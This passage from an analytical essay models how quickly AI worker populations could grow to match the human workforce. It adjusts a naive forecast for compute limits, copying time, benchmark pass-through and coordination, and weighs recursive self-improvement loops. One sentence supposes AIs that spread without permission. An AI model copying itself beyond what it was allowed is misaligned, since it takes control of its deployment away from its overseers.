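The 90-minute prediction is based on all four choices, so correcting them one at a time shows how much each contributes. Each row of the table keeps the corrections from the rows above it, and the last column gives the inflation factor for that row's correction alone.

| Correction | Growth of the AI population | Parity time | Inflation factor |
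|---|---|---|---|
| None | Doubles every ten minutes | 90 minutes | |
| Compute limits growth | 25-fold a year | 1.9 years | 11,000 |
| A generation takes a month | 25-fold a year | 1.9 years | 1 |
| A quarter of the efficiency gain reaches real work | 4.4-fold a year | 4.2 years | 2.2 |
| Coordination exponent of 0.7 | 4.4-fold a year, but output grows 2.8-fold | 6.0 years | 1.4 |

The tenfold efficiency gain in MacAskill and Moorhouse's 25-fold figure is partly a benchmark advantage, because they inferred it from the falling price of a given test score. If only a quarter of the gain, in logarithms, carries over to real work and hardware still grows 2.5-fold a year, the population's growth rate is

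$$\ln(2.5) + 0.25\,\ln(10) \approx 1.49 \text{ per year}$$

The assumption that a quarter of the gain carries over is only an illustration. The figure comes from Demirer and colleagues' comparison of software commits with releases, and they did not study running costs. If half the gain carried over, parity would take 3.0 years, close to the 3.1 years implied by Gundlach and colleagues' estimate.

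Unlike the other rows, the last row measures how long AIs take to do 500 times as much work as the original 7 million. They still equal human workers in number after 4.2 years, but reaching that amount of work takes 6.0 years, when there would be about 50 billion of them. An owner with that many copies would surely divide them into separate teams, so 6.0 years is a pessimistic figure. It also assumes that investors pay for the growth, whatever the copies produce.

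Epoch AI has published newer estimates that can be compared with the 4.4-fold growth. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's latest Nvidia chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model. That capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, which would put parity 5.1 years away. The calculation leaves out any savings from smaller models that do the same work. *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a year, which would put parity 4.1 years away. Rough proxies suggest that demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold a year. If so, hardware supply is more likely than demand to limit the number of AI workers.

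### Two choices that are largely one error

Changing the generation time made no difference in the table because compute was already limiting growth. If copying takes an hour instead of ten minutes, each delivery of new chips fills up a little later, and parity still takes 1.9 years. Making the same corrections in another order gives a very different impression:

| Correction | Parity time | Inflation factor |
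|---|---|---|
| None | 90 minutes | |
| Coordination exponent of 0.7 | 2.1 hours | 1.4 |
| A generation takes a month | 13 months | 4,400 |
| Compute limits growth | 2.8 years | 2.6 |
| A quarter of the efficiency gain reaches real work | 6.0 years | 2.2 |

Both tables end at 6.0 years because they end with the same model. But almost all of the error is attributed to free compute in the first table, and most of it to copying time in the second. Together, the two corrections lengthen the wait by a factor of 11,000 in either order, and the share attributed to each depends only on which one the modeller makes first.

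The effects of slower copying and limited compute can't be multiplied together. With unlimited compute, lengthening a generation from ten minutes to one month moves parity from 90 minutes to nine months, a factor of 4,400. Limiting compute while keeping ten-minute copying moves it from 90 minutes to 1.9 years, a factor of 11,000. Multiplying the two factors would put parity about 8,500 years away, but a model with both corrections gives 1.9 years.

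The reason is that the population grows at the slower of two rates:

$$g_A = \min\left(\frac{\ln(2)}{T},\; g_C + g_E\right)$$

where $T$ is the generation time for a population that doubles each generation. Copying time makes the first rate far too high, and free compute removes the second. A modeller who corrects either one gets a date in months or years. Both mistakes leave out the same thing, the time it takes to obtain more hardware, so they are largely one error counted twice.

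A long enough generation can slow growth even when hardware is plentiful, so misjudging generation length is not quite the same error as misjudging hardware supply. At 25-fold growth a year, the hardware and efficiency gains allow the population to double every 79 days, so a generation longer than that delays parity. At 4.4-fold growth, the threshold is 5.6 months. If the population doubled once per half-year product cycle, parity would take 4.5 years instead of 4.2.

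Copying time and free compute account for about nine-tenths of the total error on a logarithmic scale. But correcting them moves the predicted date in the first table back by 1.9 years, while correcting efficiency and coordination moves it back by about four. If a model already includes hardware, efficiency and coordination are therefore the most important choices to check.

### Other starting numbers

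Repeating the first table for both ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval gives:

| Corrections made | Start of 400,000 | Start of 7 million | Start of 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 131 minutes | 90 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Compute and generation time | 2.8 years | 1.9 years | 9 months |
| The same, with a quarter of the efficiency gain | 6.1 years | 4.2 years | 1.6 years |
| The same, with a coordination exponent of 0.7 | 8.7 years | 6.0 years | 2.4 years |

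The inflation factors are the same in every column because the size of the gap cancels out. All four corrections together lengthen the wait about 35,000-fold, whatever the starting number. The ranking of the corrections therefore stays the same, and the predicted time to parity is still months or years instead of minutes.

The year of parity is much less certain. The two ends of Epoch AI's interval give dates about an hour and a half apart in the uncorrected model and more than six years apart in the fully corrected one.

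The coordination factor would depend on the size of the gap if the copies' output had to fund growth in their number. With an exponent of 0.7, reaching the required output would take 7.2 times as long for a 500-fold gap, 2.5 times as long for the narrowest gap in the table and 18 times as long for the widest.

### When each choice is defensible

The next table gives two inflation factors for each choice. The first comes from correcting only that choice in the 90-minute prediction, and the second comes from correcting it after the other three.

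| Choice | Corrected alone | Corrected last | Defensible when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying time as generation time | 4,400 | 1 | The hardware is already there and idle, and the forecast covers hours or days |
| Compute as free | 11,000 | 5.6 | One model takes over another's chips, and the forecast is about their shares of the total |
| Benchmark scores as a growth advantage | 1 | 2.2 | People allot compute according to the score, or real work improves as fast as the score does |
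| Coordination as costless | 1.4 | 1.4 | Copies work on separate tasks, or in teams that stay the same size |

These calculations use a one-month generation, so the factor for copying time is smaller than the 26,000 of the half-year example.

A pass-through of a quarter quadrupled the wait in an earlier example, but here the factor for benchmark scores is 1 while compute is plentiful. In the earlier example, test scores drove the demand for new copies, and demand was the only limit on growth. Here the quarter applies to the efficiency gain, which makes no difference until compute is scarce. The factor is then 2.2 instead of 4 because hardware growth doesn't depend on test scores and so isn't reduced.

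### Choices that make the date too late

The corrected model can also err in the other direction, because it holds several things constant that might change in the AIs' favour.

One choice is to hold the ability of each AI instance fixed. The count of worker-equivalents assumes that a 2030 model does the same work as a 2025 model, only more cheaply, but companies could instead use better algorithms to build more capable models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to estimate how much the extra capability adds. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. By the estimates it cites, one more ECI point raises the AIs' total effective labour as much as 16% to 35% more compute for running them.

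Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If models gain ten points a year, effective labour grows 4.5-fold to 20-fold a year before any growth in hardware. If hardware also grows 2.5-fold a year, effective labour reaches parity in 1.6 to 2.6 years. The growth from higher scores replaces the efficiency gain in the earlier tables rather than adding to it.

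These numbers are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the underlying estimates are out of date and come from two studies with different tasks. The index is also made of benchmark scores, so the pass-through problem applies here too. And extra ability can replace extra workers only in some jobs. For example, even a brilliant translator would need a long time to translate a million letters.

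Assuming that hardware grows at a constant rate could also be too cautious. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article by a careers charity, points out that a chip might cost \$2 an hour to run and do work worth \$20 or even \$200. Companies would then spend trillions of dollars on more chips, and they could use their AI workers to make chips faster. If hardware grew fivefold a year instead of 2.5-fold, the 4.2 years would shrink to 2.8.

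There is no sign of that acceleration yet. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. It sees some evidence of further slowing, but the change is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. If hardware growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, parity would take 6.3 years, so this assumption could be wrong in either direction.

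Leaving out a critical population size can also make a model predict too late a date. A modeller who measured only a small group might see it shrinking and conclude that parity would never come. In the 500-fold case, including a critical size would hardly change the date, because the population starts so far above the 463 units in Crawley and Tanaka's example. The critical size matters more for AIs that spread without permission, because they might start in small numbers.

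AIs could outnumber the people who build them before they match the world's workforce, and they may already do so. Epoch AI puts the combined staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000 people, and seven million worker-equivalents are 700 times as many. This matters little at present because AIs can't do enough of those people's work. If that changed, the growth rates in every table above could change too.

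### Whether AI research can speed itself up

All the corrected dates assume that AI makes no additional contribution to AI research. But better models help researchers find better algorithms, which produce better models. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis of civilizational risk, points out that such a loop can exist without growth being fast. Limited compute, slow experiments or diminishing returns could all weaken it.

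Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the loop would have to be. They define a *self-sustaining acceleration* as progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute. In a simplified notation, their condition is

$$r \times u \times v > 1$$

Here $r$ is the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to how fast research effort grows. The term $u$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, and $v$ is the number of ECI points models gain when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient (one natural-log unit).

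They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so $r$ is $\ln(3)/\ln(3)$, or 1. From the relation between compute and ECI scores, they estimate that $v$ is about 6.5. The condition then holds if $u$ is greater than $1/6.5$, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point would have to make research about 15% more productive.

For the current value, they use the period since February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI sped up engineering work at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 ECI points, that is

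$$u \approx \frac{\ln(4)}{16} \approx 0.087$$

or about 9% per point, so the loop has about 56% of the strength it needs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Those figures would give only 2% to 4% per point.

The comparison with 15% depends heavily on $r$. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, in which algorithms of all kinds improve tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, $r$ is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which would put the 9% estimate above it. But research effort may have been growing faster than that recently because labs now use so many AI agents, and this would lower $r$ again. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and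 says they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

A feedback loop below the threshold can still make parity arrive sooner. In the model, if $r \times u \times v$ stays at 0.56, feedback eventually multiplies the effect of growth in outside inputs by $1/(1-0.56)$, or about 2.3. The measured trends presumably include some of this effect already, so adding all of it to them would count that part twice. If feedback doubled the logarithm of the yearly efficiency gain, and a quarter of the gain still reached real work, parity would take 3.0 years instead of 4.2.

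The loop does seem to be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI found that its researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling about once a month, nearly the same rate. But these figures only measure how much OpenAI uses its agents, not how much the agents discover.

In an experiment, METR paid for AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of \$2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps to pick apples but can reach only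 some of them.

AI might also speed up only one part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them to almost zero. Total efficiency nearly doubles, but further gains then depend on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also think AI progress could accelerate on narrow tasks with easily checked results, such as optimising code, without AI getting much better at most other jobs. This would have little effect on when AIs could replace the wider workforce.

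### Why some people expect much stronger feedback

People who expect a rapid acceleration think the recent average is a poor guide to AIs that can do a researcher's whole job. 80,000 Hours argues that the outcome then depends mainly on whether doubling the research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms on a fixed number of chips. If it does, each doubling of the AI research workforce improves the algorithms enough to double the workforce again. Based on estimates from past research, 80,000 Hours thinks there is a good chance of this, though the returns could be too low.

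Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, estimates that automating AI research would most likely squeeze three years of progress into one. Each year, better algorithms have more than tripled the number of AIs that a given set of chips can run. Three years of that growth in a single year would turn 10 million digital workers into 270 million.

In the 500-fold case, if efficiency improves at the faster rate for the first year and then goes back to tripling annually, parity takes 2.0 years instead of 3.1. This assumes hardware grows 2.5-fold a year throughout. If the faster progress continued, parity would take 1.5 years. Even with feedback this strong, it still takes thousands of times longer than 90 minutes.

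Several people close to the field expect AI research to be automated soon. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a probability of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement. The references in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) list a November 2026 forecast by the AI Futures Project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". However, full automation would not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, because new ideas could become harder to find faster than the AIs improved.

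In another loop, more capable AIs earn more money and their owners spend it on compute. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this economic loop and the research loop can together overcome diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loop out of their calibration, partly because they expect it to work more slowly. Including it would lower their 15% threshold.

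Any forecast based on feedback also needs a generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that modellers have neglected this parameter. He shows that growth can be faster than exponential but can't become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

Suppose an AI population doubles in the first round of improvement, grows fourfold in the second, 16-fold in the third and 256-fold in the fourth. Ignoring all other limits, it closes a 500-fold gap during the fourth round. If each round takes three months, because the AIs have to run experiments and train a new model, closing the gap takes 9 to 12 months. Using a ten-minute copying time for each round instead reduces the prediction to 30 to 40 minutes.
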